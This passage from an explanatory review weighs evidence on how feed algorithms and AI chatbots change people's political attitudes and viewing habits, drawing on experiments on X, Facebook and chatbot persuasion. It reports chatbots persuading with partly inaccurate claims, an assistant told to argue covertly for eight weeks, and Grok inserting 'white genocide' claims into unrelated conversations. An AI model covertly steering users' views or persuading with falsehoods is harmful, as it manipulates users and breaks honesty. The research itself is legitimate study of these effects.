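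There is still little direct evidence that deployed recommenders have learned to change their users, and Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how often manipulative influence occurs in practice. Audits of what a feed promotes can't settle the matter alone because, as *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) notes in describing a common criticism of automated audits, the algorithm may merely reflect preferences it has learned from its users. A better test would train one recommender for the next click and another for long-run engagement, assign each to a random group, and offer both groups the same menu after a period without either recommender. If the long-run engagement group's choices had moved further towards whatever keeps people using the app, Russell's claim would have much stronger support.

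A feed can also serve people badly without changing them. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, collected the feeds of 715 American users of X in autumn 2024. They asked participants about their values and used a language model to label which of 19 basic values, such as tradition or caring, each post expressed. They then compared how each person ranked the values with how often each value appeared in posts from accounts the person followed and how strongly the algorithm promoted it.

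On a scale from −1 to 1, people's own values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with what the algorithm promoted. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). A replication again found a mismatch for Democrats, but a slight match for Republicans.

Epstein and colleagues suggest replies explain much of the gap. People mostly liked and reposted things that matched their values, but Democrats replied slightly more often to posts that conflicted with theirs. X at one time gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A user who replied angrily to a post could therefore be shown more posts like it and reply to those too. The researchers say this explanation still needs a causal test, and they have little data on replies. They recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies with usable labels, and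 only about 65 of these were replies if the 6.8% share they report applies here.

A system that predicts replies one post at a time could produce this loop from reactions people already have, without planning ahead or changing what users value. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports a similar gap on Twitter (now X). Ranking by engagement led people to spend more time on the platform, but they only slightly preferred the tweets it selected to those in a chronological feed, and they were less likely to prefer the political tweets it selected.

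According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, responded to the study by saying that the algorithm no longer favours replies in this way. Bier said that X had recently multiplied the weight of predicted replies to friends' posts by 15, and that this cut ragebait in the feed by an order of magnitude. That figure doesn't show whether years of angry replies had changed what the people writing them wanted to see.

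## What happens when a feed algorithm is switched on, off or altered

Several research teams have randomly assigned real users to different feeds and then surveyed their opinions. The results seem to conflict. Turning off the ranking algorithm for Facebook and Instagram users had no detectable effect on their politics, but turning it on for X users did have an effect. To interpret these results, it helps to consider whether each feed's effects could have persisted in the user, the account, the algorithm's model of the user, or the user's surroundings.

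### Turning the ranking off

During the 2020 US election campaign, Meta and outside academics ran a set of experiments with consenting users. The best known showed a random group of users the newest posts first, while the rest kept the usual ranked feed (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*).

People with the new feed spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook, the share of content from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%, uncivil content fell by almost half, and content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, according to Iyer's (2023) summary in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in their hostility to the other party, division over issues, knowledge of the election or participation in politics.

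Two companion experiments kept the ranking but changed which posts people saw. One removed all reshared posts. The other moved posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups down the feed, which cut people's exposure to them by about a third. Neither had a detectable effect on polarization, and the second found no effect on any of the eight attitudes it tested.

The researchers suggested several explanations, which Iyer collects. Three months may be too short. Political news is a small part of what people see on Facebook, and Facebook is only part of what they read. The people with chronological feeds also had friends whose feeds were still ranked, so an algorithm had helped select many of the posts those friends passed on. In that case, the algorithm still influenced participants through their friends, which the experiment couldn't prevent.

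Another problem with treating these results as evidence that ranking has no effect on politics is that the participants had used ranked feeds before the experiment began. The experiment therefore tested whether three months without ranking would undo any effects it had already had. If the algorithm had made someone slightly more hostile to the other party in 2016, and she had stayed that way, removing it in 2020 would change nothing. Her answers would look the same as those of someone the algorithm had never affected.

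### What the ranked feed was like that autumn

The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December, and Meta changed Facebook's ordinary algorithm partway through. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that Meta made 63 emergency changes around the election to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The comparison group therefore had an unusual feed for part of the study, and the original paper did not mention this.

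Using another Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in the period after the election. Guess and colleagues had reported 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% drop and were in place throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm would still have shown about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed (1 − 0.591/0.76). This estimate is rough because the two studies define untrustworthy content differently and a surge in election misinformation could have hidden a larger effect of the changes.

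The dispute is mainly about what people saw, but it also affects how to interpret the results on attitudes. If Meta had made its ranked feed calmer than usual, comparing it with a chronological feed would provide weaker evidence about the effects of the feed people had in an ordinary month.

Critics have also questioned the project's independence. The University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports that the academics had final say over what they wrote, and that Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. Michael Wagner, the project's appointed observer, called the studies rigorous but concluded that Meta had influenced the agenda enough to limit the researchers' independence. His conclusion seems a good reason to want experiments run without a company's help, though it gives no particular reason to doubt the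 null results.

### Switching X's algorithm on

In 2023, users of X could choose between an algorithmic feed, called "For you", and a chronological feed of accounts they followed. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this setting to run an experiment independently of the company. They recruited active US users through the polling firm YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds, and paid them a small sum to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey had 4,965 respondents.

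About three-quarters of them had been using X's default algorithmic feed, and the rest the chronological one. Random assignment therefore produced four groups, two that kept their old feed and two that switched. This let the researchers measure the effect of turning the algorithm on separately from the effect of turning it off.

Among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on several questions than those who stayed. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime (42.5% against 37.8%). They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.

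The researchers also combined related questions into indexes. These are the effects in standard deviations, each compared with people who kept their original feed:

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Use of X | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11* | +0.04 |
| Investigations into Trump unacceptable | +0.08* | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on Ukraine | +0.12* | +0.01 |
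| All policy and news attitudes together | +0.12* | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

*Statistically significant at the 5% level.

If attitudes follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.12 standard deviations moves the median person to about the 55th percentile. That is modest, but considerable for changing one setting for seven weeks.

The null result for switching the algorithm off is quite precise because 3,759 people started on the algorithmic feed. The reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to +0.06 for the overall attitude index. If seven weeks without the algorithm had undone a shift as large as the one that switching it on produced in the other group, the estimate would have been about −0.12, far outside that range.

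The attitudes that changed were mostly opinions about current events. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), a summary published by the University of St. Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that such opinions change more easily than political identities, which may take far longer than seven weeks to change. Policy priorities come closest to preferences as defined earlier, but even they could have changed because people's beliefs did. Someone may rank crime higher because her feed has convinced her that there is more of it. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the effect, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

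### The accounts people followed

Gauthier and colleagues think the algorithm had a lasting effect because it changed whom people followed. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in each of a participant's two feeds. The algorithmic feed contained about 20% more conservative posts and 27% more posts from political activists than the chronological feed, but 58% fewer from news organisations.

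When a user follows an activist on X, the activist's posts appear in her chronological feed as well as her algorithmic one. In the group that started on the chronological feed, people who switched to the algorithm became 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow at least one conservative account. Most of the difference came from follows of conservative activists. The researchers found no significant effect on how many people followed liberal accounts or news outlets.

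They then checked what these people would see if they returned to the chronological feed. After the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts in chronological feeds was 9 percentage points, or about 60%, higher for those who had switched to the algorithm than for those who hadn't. The two groups' feeds had shown no such difference before the experiment. The comparison includes only the minority of participants who ran the extension, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain, but the difference is direct evidence that part of the change persisted in the account.

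The same mechanism could explain why switching the algorithm off had no effect. People who left the algorithmic feed still followed the accounts they had found there. They saw more posts from news outlets and fewer from liberal activists, but the share of conservative content in their feeds did not change significantly. Gauthier and colleagues argue that this could also explain Meta's null results, because Facebook users who stopped getting a ranked feed still followed the same pages and belonged to the same groups.

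This is a good explanation for how an effect could last, but the experiment doesn't show that the new follows caused the new opinions. The researchers randomised the feed but let people choose whom to follow. Someone might have changed her mind because of posts the algorithm showed her, and only then followed the activist. If so, her new opinions might have lasted even if she had unfollowed every account she added.

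### Different people, different starting points

The two halves of the experiment also involved different kinds of people, because participants had chosen their original feeds or had never changed them. Those originally on the chronological feed were slightly older, more likely to have a college education (63% against 56%) and more likely to use X for serious news (73% against 68%). The results still held when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics. But someone who turns off the default may care more about controlling what she reads, and Gauthier and colleagues accept that such differences could contribute to the asymmetry.

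Suppose that people who choose a chronological feed react strongly when an algorithm starts choosing posts for them, while people who accept the default algorithmic feed hardly react to any feed. Switching the algorithm on would then affect the first group, and switching it off would have little effect on the second, even if all the algorithm's effects disappeared the day someone turned it off.

The paper concludes that initial exposure to the algorithm has persistent effects on attitudes, but this is an inference from comparing different people. Nobody in the study had the algorithm switched on and then off again, and the final survey came at the end of the seven weeks, with no later follow-up. Celia Díaz Catalán, an outside expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), points out that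 nobody knows whether the effect lasts, grows or fades.

A follow-up experiment could settle much of this by switching chronological users to the algorithm for seven weeks and then back for another seven, and having a random half of them drop the accounts they had added. If both halves kept their new opinions, the change would be in the people themselves. If only the half that kept the accounts also kept their new opinions, the change would depend on the accounts. If everyone's opinions returned to where they started, the difference between the original groups would more likely explain the asymmetry.

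So far, the evidence for lasting changes in which accounts people follow is stronger than the evidence for lasting changes in their opinions. An account stays on a user's list until the user removes it, and they may never make the effort.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching an algorithm off changes thousands of posts at once, many of them unrelated to politics. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) instead targeted one kind of post in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. *Science* published a version of the study in 2025.

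Participants installed a browser extension that reordered their "For you" feed on X before they saw it. A language model scored each political post on eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. The researchers classed a post as polarizing if it had at least four of these features. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw before the intervention.

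In the summer of 2024, 1,256 people completed the study. After three days with no changes, one experiment pushed these posts far down the feed for a week, and a parallel one added more of them. Each had its own control group. The first cut exposure to the posts by 91% and the second raised it by 23%.

On a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), people who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group did, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of the long-term rise in partisan hostility in the United States. But both estimates are imprecise, with confidence intervals from just above zero to 4 or 5 degrees.

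Participants probably didn't guess what the experiment was testing. About three-quarters said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, and the others guessed at changes the researchers had not made.

Participants answered the follow-up survey outside X the day after the intervention ended, so any effect still present had lasted at least overnight without the altered feed. It may already have been fading. People who saw fewer hostile posts were 3.2 degrees warmer towards the other party in surveys taken inside the feed during the week, and 2.1 degrees warmer in the follow-up, although the difference between the two figures could easily be chance. In the in-feed surveys, people were also less angry and sad when they saw fewer hostile posts, and angrier and sadder when they saw more. The follow-up found no significant difference in emotions. Piccardi and colleagues say they did not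 test whether the effects persist.

In this study, demoting hostile posts changed how people felt, whereas switching off the algorithm in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment did not. One possible reason is that the extension also demoted hostile posts from accounts a person already followed, while a chronological feed leaves them in. This fits the idea that what people keep seeing matters more than whether an algorithm chose it. However, the studies measured different sets of outcomes. Hostility to the other party, which the extension changed in a week, was the outcome that did not change when Gauthier and colleagues' participants switched feeds.

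An effect on feelings can appear even sooner. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* found that Twitter users felt worse about their political opponents immediately after reading tweets selected by the engagement algorithm than after reading tweets from a chronological feed. The paper says it is unclear whether such effects last. It adds that Meta's experiment couldn't capture changes in what people choose to post when an algorithm rewards certain content. Those changes would persist in the posts around users.

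Liu and colleagues' experiments with an imitation of YouTube changed what people watched but barely moved their opinions, which supports a similar distinction between what people see and what they think. The change in viewing came mostly from the ranking, which existed only for one session on a site built for the study. The researchers measured opinions straight after the viewing, so the results don't show whether even the small shifts lasted until the next day.

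### The bedtime clips and the taste they may have revealed

The celebrity bedtime messages that Luo and colleagues studied are the clearest case of a small change to a feed with effects that lasted for weeks. During the campaign, late-night use in the treatment group rose by 14.75% measured day by day, or 13.8% measured over the whole week, and part of the increase remained eight weeks later.

The intervention was very small. The clips generally lasted less than thirty seconds, and the platform boosted at most one per user, while a user's feed typically contains about 400 videos a day. Only 18.5% of the treatment group received a clip, compared with 2.3% of the control group.

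If the extra recipients account for the whole effect, the clip raised their late-night use by an amount equal to 93% of the average among users who didn't receive it. The increase must have been a smaller percentage of the recipients' own usual viewing, because most of them opened the app at night, while the average includes many people who never did.

Luo and colleagues conclude that the algorithm had detected a taste that users already had. In their account, it had underestimated how much some people liked celebrity content and therefore rarely showed it to them, so it never collected the evidence that would have corrected the mistake. The campaign made the algorithm show them this content, they responded, and the algorithm changed their feeds accordingly.

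It is hard to believe that one short clip gave people a new taste that lasted for two months, so something about the users must have been there already. Whether it was a liking for celebrities is another matter. The changes in people's feeds offer a way to check:

| Category | Share of recommended videos without the campaign | Relative change in the eight weeks after it |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 3.92% | +3.9% |
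| Astrology and fortune-telling | 0.18% | +3.0% |
| Anime and comics | 3.19% | +2.5% |
| Sports | 1.83% | +1.3% |
| Celebrity entertainment | 2.03% | +0.6% |
| Film and TV | 9.63% | 0.0% |
| Books | 1.26% | −2.4% |

The celebrity category's share of the feed rose by about 0.01 percentage points, while the share of games rose by about 0.15. If the algorithm had learned that these people liked celebrities, the celebrity category should have had one of the largest gains. Luo and colleagues point out that categories popular with celebrity fans did gain more, so the algorithm may have found a broader liking for light entertainment. But even that description fits loosely, because comedy gained only 0.1% and film and television gained nothing.

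The researchers also tested whether the effect depended on how much celebrity content people had been getting. They expected the largest response from people in the middle, whose tastes would be hardest for the algorithm to predict, and the estimates follow this pattern. Recommendations of celebrity videos rose by 1.1% and 1.7% in two of the middle groups and hardly changed among those who already saw the most. But the differences between the groups are not statistically significant, and the estimates cover only the campaign week. The prediction is also debatable. If an algorithm fails to detect a taste because it never shows the relevant content, the people who had seen the least should have had the most to reveal.

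The algorithm might instead have learned something about the time of day, which the platform's ranking takes into account. A clip that kept someone watching at 2 a.m. would have been evidence that she was willing to stay up. The algorithm could then have shown her the kinds of videos that hold people's attention at that hour, plausibly games and anime.

This would also explain why the effect was concentrated at night. In the first week after the campaign, late-night use was 6.9% higher in the treatment group, but total use was only 0.9% higher. If viewing between 1 and 5 a.m. made up a tenth of all viewing, the extra late-night use alone would have raised the total by about 0.7%. Better predictions of what someone likes should also increase use at other times of day.

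The fading of the effect is also some evidence against a newly discovered taste. If the algorithm had corrected a mistake about a stable preference, the benefit should have lasted. It may have lasted while the control group caught up, because the platform learns from everyone and keeps testing new recommendations. But the decline could equally mean that part of the original response was temporary.

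Some of the change may have been in the viewers, since people who stay up late for a week can get used to it. Luo and colleagues argue against habit as an explanation because habit would repeat people's old viewing and wouldn't reshape their feeds across so many categories. That is a reasonable objection to a habit of watching particular videos, but a habit of staying up late would change when people watch, which could also change the categories.

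The experiment gives good evidence that the algorithm's model of its users preserved much of the effect, but rather weak evidence that the algorithm had detected a taste for celebrities. Nobody asked the viewers whether they wanted to be watching at that hour, which would have been useful to know because the campaign aimed to get people to bed. Someone can reveal a preference for one more video by watching it, while sincerely wishing that the app would let her sleep.

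### Fox News viewers who watched CNN

Television is a useful comparison because an ordinary channel has no list of followed accounts and doesn't learn from each viewer. In *The Manifold Effects of Partisan Media on Viewers' Beliefs and Attitudes* (2022), David Broockman and Joshua Kalla describe an experiment with regular viewers of Fox News, the conservative American channel. They paid a random group of these viewers $15 an hour to watch its rival, CNN, for up to seven hours a week for a month in September 2020.

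At the end of the month, these viewers differed from the control group in their beliefs about current events, their views on COVID-19 policy and their ratings of Trump. They were also more likely to agree that Fox would not report a mistake by Trump. These were committed viewers in the middle of an election campaign, yet their politics were evidently less fixed than the Meta results might suggest.

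But when Broockman and Kalla surveyed the viewers again after the payments had stopped, most of the effects had largely faded, and the viewers had generally gone back to Fox. Their beliefs and opinions had changed for a few weeks, but nothing in their surroundings helped maintain the change. The Beijing students who kept reading foreign news after their quizzes ended had come to value it enough to pay for access, but the Fox viewers apparently had not come to value CNN in the same way.

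A month of CNN changed Fox viewers' news much more than seven weeks of a different feed changed X users' news, yet its effects faded when the viewers stopped watching. If the effect on X lasts, the accounts users followed are therefore a more plausible explanation than a permanent change of mind, because those accounts keep supplying posts. The comparison is imperfect because the Fox viewers returned to a channel that actively disputed what they had just learned. An X user who went back to her chronological feed would find most of her old accounts there, along with a few new ones that kept making the same arguments.

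## How strong AI persuasion is and how long it lasts

In most experiments on AI persuasion, a participant talks to a chatbot inside a survey for about ten minutes and never uses it again. This leaves nothing like the new accounts that X users had followed, so if her attitude is still different a month later, the change is probably in her rather than in the accounts she follows or an algorithm's model of her.

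### One conversation and a month's wait

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study, with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

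Talking with GPT-4o moved people's agreement by about 9 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for reading a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained, or about 3 to 4 points. The researchers also estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move agreement by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start, but these are immediate effects.

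Opinions about well-known politicians seem harder to move. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) studied voters in three countries, including more than 2,300 Americans in the summer of 2024. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that Kamala Harris supporters who talked with a pro-Trump chatbot for about six minutes moved almost four points towards him on a 100-point scale. Trump supporters who talked with a pro-Harris chatbot moved about 2.3 points towards her. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that roughly a third of the effect remained a month later. A third of these shifts is only about one point, which is hard to measure precisely.

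Earlier results on persistence were mixed. The review *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) describes an experiment in which three rounds of conversation reduced belief in conspiracy theories by up to 20%, with effects that could last two months. But OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports an effect of only 0.8% a week after spoken conversations about party preference.

The effects of a conversation with an AI may also last no longer than those of other kinds of persuasion. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compared a chatbot that argued in favour of immigration with a video of a human advocate doing the same. Both still had an effect five weeks later, and the researchers couldn't distinguish the two effects either initially or at five weeks.

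### AI against expert persuaders

A video is a fairly weak opponent because it can't answer objections. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with people who could answer them. In three experiments on UK policy issues, they matched participants live with either an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which.

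The human persuaders included 87 top performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, 4.6 points less than AI did. AI also beat the tournament's top performers by 5.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders.

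Forty-three debaters then spent two four-hour sessions studying the AI that had beaten them. They could see how each of their conversations had gone and what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they used more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could easily be due to chance, and the AI was still 4.1 points ahead.

A fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity raised it by about 7 pence. Everyone had to type, so the experiment doesn't show whether AI would also outperform canvassers face to face.

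### What is left after several months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 people from the policy experiments re-rated their attitudes. The table shows these results alongside those from the shorter follow-ups.

| Persuader and subject | Immediate effect | Effect at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on policy (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) | About 9 points | 36–42% of it left after one month |
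| Chatbots on US candidates (Lin and colleagues) | About 2 to 4 points among opponents | Roughly a third left after one month |
| AI on policy (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |
| Humans on policy (same study) | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, not significant |
| AI on donations (same study) | 21 pence of £1 | Not detectable after about 4.5 months |

The remaining 1.9-point effect is statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from trivial to about a quarter of the original. The follow-up also wasn't preregistered. Still, people who had talked with an AI were as likely to return for the follow-up as those who had talked with a human, and a wish to please the researchers is unlikely to have lasted ten months.

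The decay seems to slow down. If an effect of 12.9 points lost 60% of its size every month, it would fall to about 0.1 points after five months and practically nothing after ten. The comparison is loose because the one-month and ten-month figures come from different models and people. But the figures fit a large temporary shift combined with a small lasting one.

These results are evidence that some of the effect of AI persuasion lasts, but much of it fades, so the immediate figure should not be treated as the number of minds changed. A campaign might get most of the 12.9 points if it reached voters the night before an election, but only two points if it reached them the previous winter.

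### Why the quantity of information matters

In the 2025 study, giving models information about the participant added only about 0.4 points, although many people had expected AI to persuade by tailoring its arguments to each person. Telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence helped much more, producing an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Instructions to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to use experienced canvassers' listening techniques, did worse than the plain instruction.

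Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across the different instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all experimental conditions.

The 2026 study comes closer to a causal test. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, and it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

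Removing 25 claims therefore reduced the AI's effect by about 0.17 points per claim, compared with 0.3 in the earlier study. One explanation is diminishing returns, with the thirtieth claim adding less than the third. But the restriction also changed the length and timing of messages, so it doesn't prove that having fewer claims caused the reduction. A long list of arguments might also impress people who don't weigh each one, or be more likely to include one that suits the listener.

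The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. When one version of GPT-4o was told to persuade with information, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. But the false claims don't seem to be what made models persuasive, since telling another model to make up information increased its inaccurate claims without making it more persuasive. It seems more likely that models run short of good evidence when they try to produce a lot of it quickly.

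### Eight weeks of covert argument

All of these experiments put people into a persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that tries to persuade only when an opportunity arises. They built a general-purpose assistant with web search, voice and image features, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups.

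In the covert group, the assistant argued for eight weeks against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. It was told to raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when it fit naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant. At the end, each person in one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

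The covert campaign moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of one question, these are shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero in a study of this size.

Exposure explains part of the difference. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because it is relevant to everyday questions about work and money. They expected nearly everyone to encounter it, but after five weeks only a third of the covert group had. They then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home screen, which raised the share to 60% by the end of the study. The assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations.

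But the people it did reach hardly moved either. Being in the covert group raised the chance of having at least one conversation that argued the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that figure gives the effect on the people reached:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is still about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for persuasion had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their attitudes did not change more. The effect showed no sign of building up across the weekly surveys.

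Basic income also came up only briefly in the covert conversations. The sentences naming it totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversations. If persuasion depends on the amount of information, a passing remark in a discussion of someone's budget should have little effect.

Differences in timing make the two figures harder to compare. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but many people in the covert group had last heard an argument days or weeks before the final survey. Among people who'd had a conversation with an opening for the subject in the previous 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.10, about three times the overall figure. These people weren't randomly chosen, so this is only suggestive evidence that timing mattered. If the open conversation's effect had faded as GPT-4o's did in the 2025 study, it would have been around 0.14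 after a month, or four times the overall covert effect rather than ten times.

Nobody knows how long either effect lasted. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. This was understandable, but the survey would also have measured how much of the open conversation's effect remained.

### Influence outside surveys

The experiment is good evidence that a company would struggle to change many people's views on one political issue by slipping short arguments into ordinary conversations. The conditions favoured persuasion, since participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, few of them probably held firm views on basic income, and the researchers added features to steer people towards the subject. Abortion came up in only 0.04% of conversations and immigration in 0.3%.

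A more determined company could do more by having its assistant argue at greater length, or by training a model to persuade instead of just instructing it to. But the company would also be easier to catch. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects, and people noticed at once. Even the restrained assistant in the experiment made users slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they sent about as many messages as everyone else.

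Having few chances to bring up a subject matters much less when users raise it themselves. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, in which about 0.5% of US conversations in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting. Such conversations are a small share, but they can be long and full of information, like the ones that persuade people in surveys. Someone who asks an assistant which kettle to buy has also raised the subject, so the results for basic income are weak evidence about commercial persuasion.

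There is a larger gap in the evidence on repeated open conversations. If someone discusses politics with the same chatbot every week, each conversation might renew the effect on her views before it fades. Or she might have heard all the chatbot's arguments by the third week, so that later conversations add little. The covert experiment can't settle this, since most of its participants heard very little.

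### Beliefs or preferences?

Most of these studies measured agreement with a policy, which depends on both what people want and what they think the policy would do. Someone may come to support a basic income because a chatbot told her that recipients in a trial kept working. In the terms used earlier, this is a change of belief, and it counts as a change of preference only if she would still rank the policy higher after learning that the claim was false.

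The importance of information suggests that much of the effect of AI persuasion is on beliefs. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI in 2026, participants' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were fell by about 12 points, roughly twice as much as their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation or how well they felt understood. In the donation experiment, too, the AI was instructed to explain what a gift would achieve.

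A pilot for the covert experiment gives more direct evidence. Velez and colleagues asked their users to discuss social media with the assistant, which was instructed either to present the mental health benefits of social media or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved a five-question index by 0.17 standard deviations while the instruction was active. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later, and after nine weeks it was 0.03 and no longer significant.

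The questions didn't all move together:

| Statement | During the pilot | Three weeks later | Eight weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists agree that social media harms mental health | −0.19* | −0.08* | −0.11* |
| Too much social media harms young people | −0.18* | −0.13* | −0.07 |
| Under-16s should be banned from social media | −0.05 | −0.06 | −0.02 |

*Statistically significant at the 5% level. Effects are in standard deviations, and negative numbers mean less agreement.

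The chatbot changed people's beliefs about what scientists think, and part of that change lasted for two months. Their support for a ban barely moved, though the pilot could have missed a shift of up to about 0.12. This shows that a chatbot can cause a lasting change in belief without a comparable change in what people want done.

To find out whether preferences also changed, researchers could give everyone the same accurate summary at the follow-up and then ask them to choose. If the persuaded group still chose differently, false or one-sided beliefs about the facts would be a less likely explanation. The donation follow-up offered a new choice but no such summary, and by then there was no detectable difference between the groups.

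### Does noticing the influence protect people?

People can be persuaded by a chatbot even when they realise it is trying to persuade them. In the basic income experiment, the open chatbot shifted people's views by 0.36 standard deviations, although they rated it 1.55 standard deviations higher than a chatbot discussing autumn on whether it was trying to persuade them, and 1.28 higher on whether the conversation felt biased. The covert assistant raised these ratings by only about 0.13 and 0.12 standard deviations, and shifted views far less.

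Noticing the influence therefore isn't enough to prevent a large immediate effect. The result doesn't show that noticing made people easier to persuade, because the open chatbot also argued at much greater length. Hidden influence had a weaker effect than open argument in this experiment, though it may still wrong people in a way that open argument doesn't.

Some kinds of awareness may make people less susceptible to AI persuasion. Velez and colleagues cite two studies from 2026. Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison found that language models were less persuasive when people perceived them as politically biased, and Reed Orchinik and David Rand found that a brief lesson in AI literacy helped protect people from political persuasion. But research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues has not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive. Learning that a machine wrote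 a message gives a reader little reason to discount it, unlike learning that the message is slanted.

A suspicious reader still has to work out which claims to reject, and people seem to be bad at this. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up (correlation 0.05). Participants' sense of having learned a lot was also as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

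## How regular use changes people's desire for the system itself

The persuasion experiments tested whether chatbots change people's views on subjects such as immigration or a basic income. Using a chatbot or a feed might also change how much people want to use it again. If Hanna watches an hour of clips today partly because she watched an hour a day last month, using the app has increased her demand for it.

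### A stock of past use

Economists model habit formation with a stock, a number that grows when someone uses something and fades when she doesn't. A simple version is

tomorrow's stock = (1 − *d*) × today's stock + today's use

where *d* is the share of the stock that fades each day. If *d* is 0.1 and Hanna watches 60 minutes a day, her stock settles at 600, because a tenth of 600 fades each day and 60 minutes of viewing replaces it. If she quits, the stock halves in about 6.6 days (ln 0.5 / ln 0.9).

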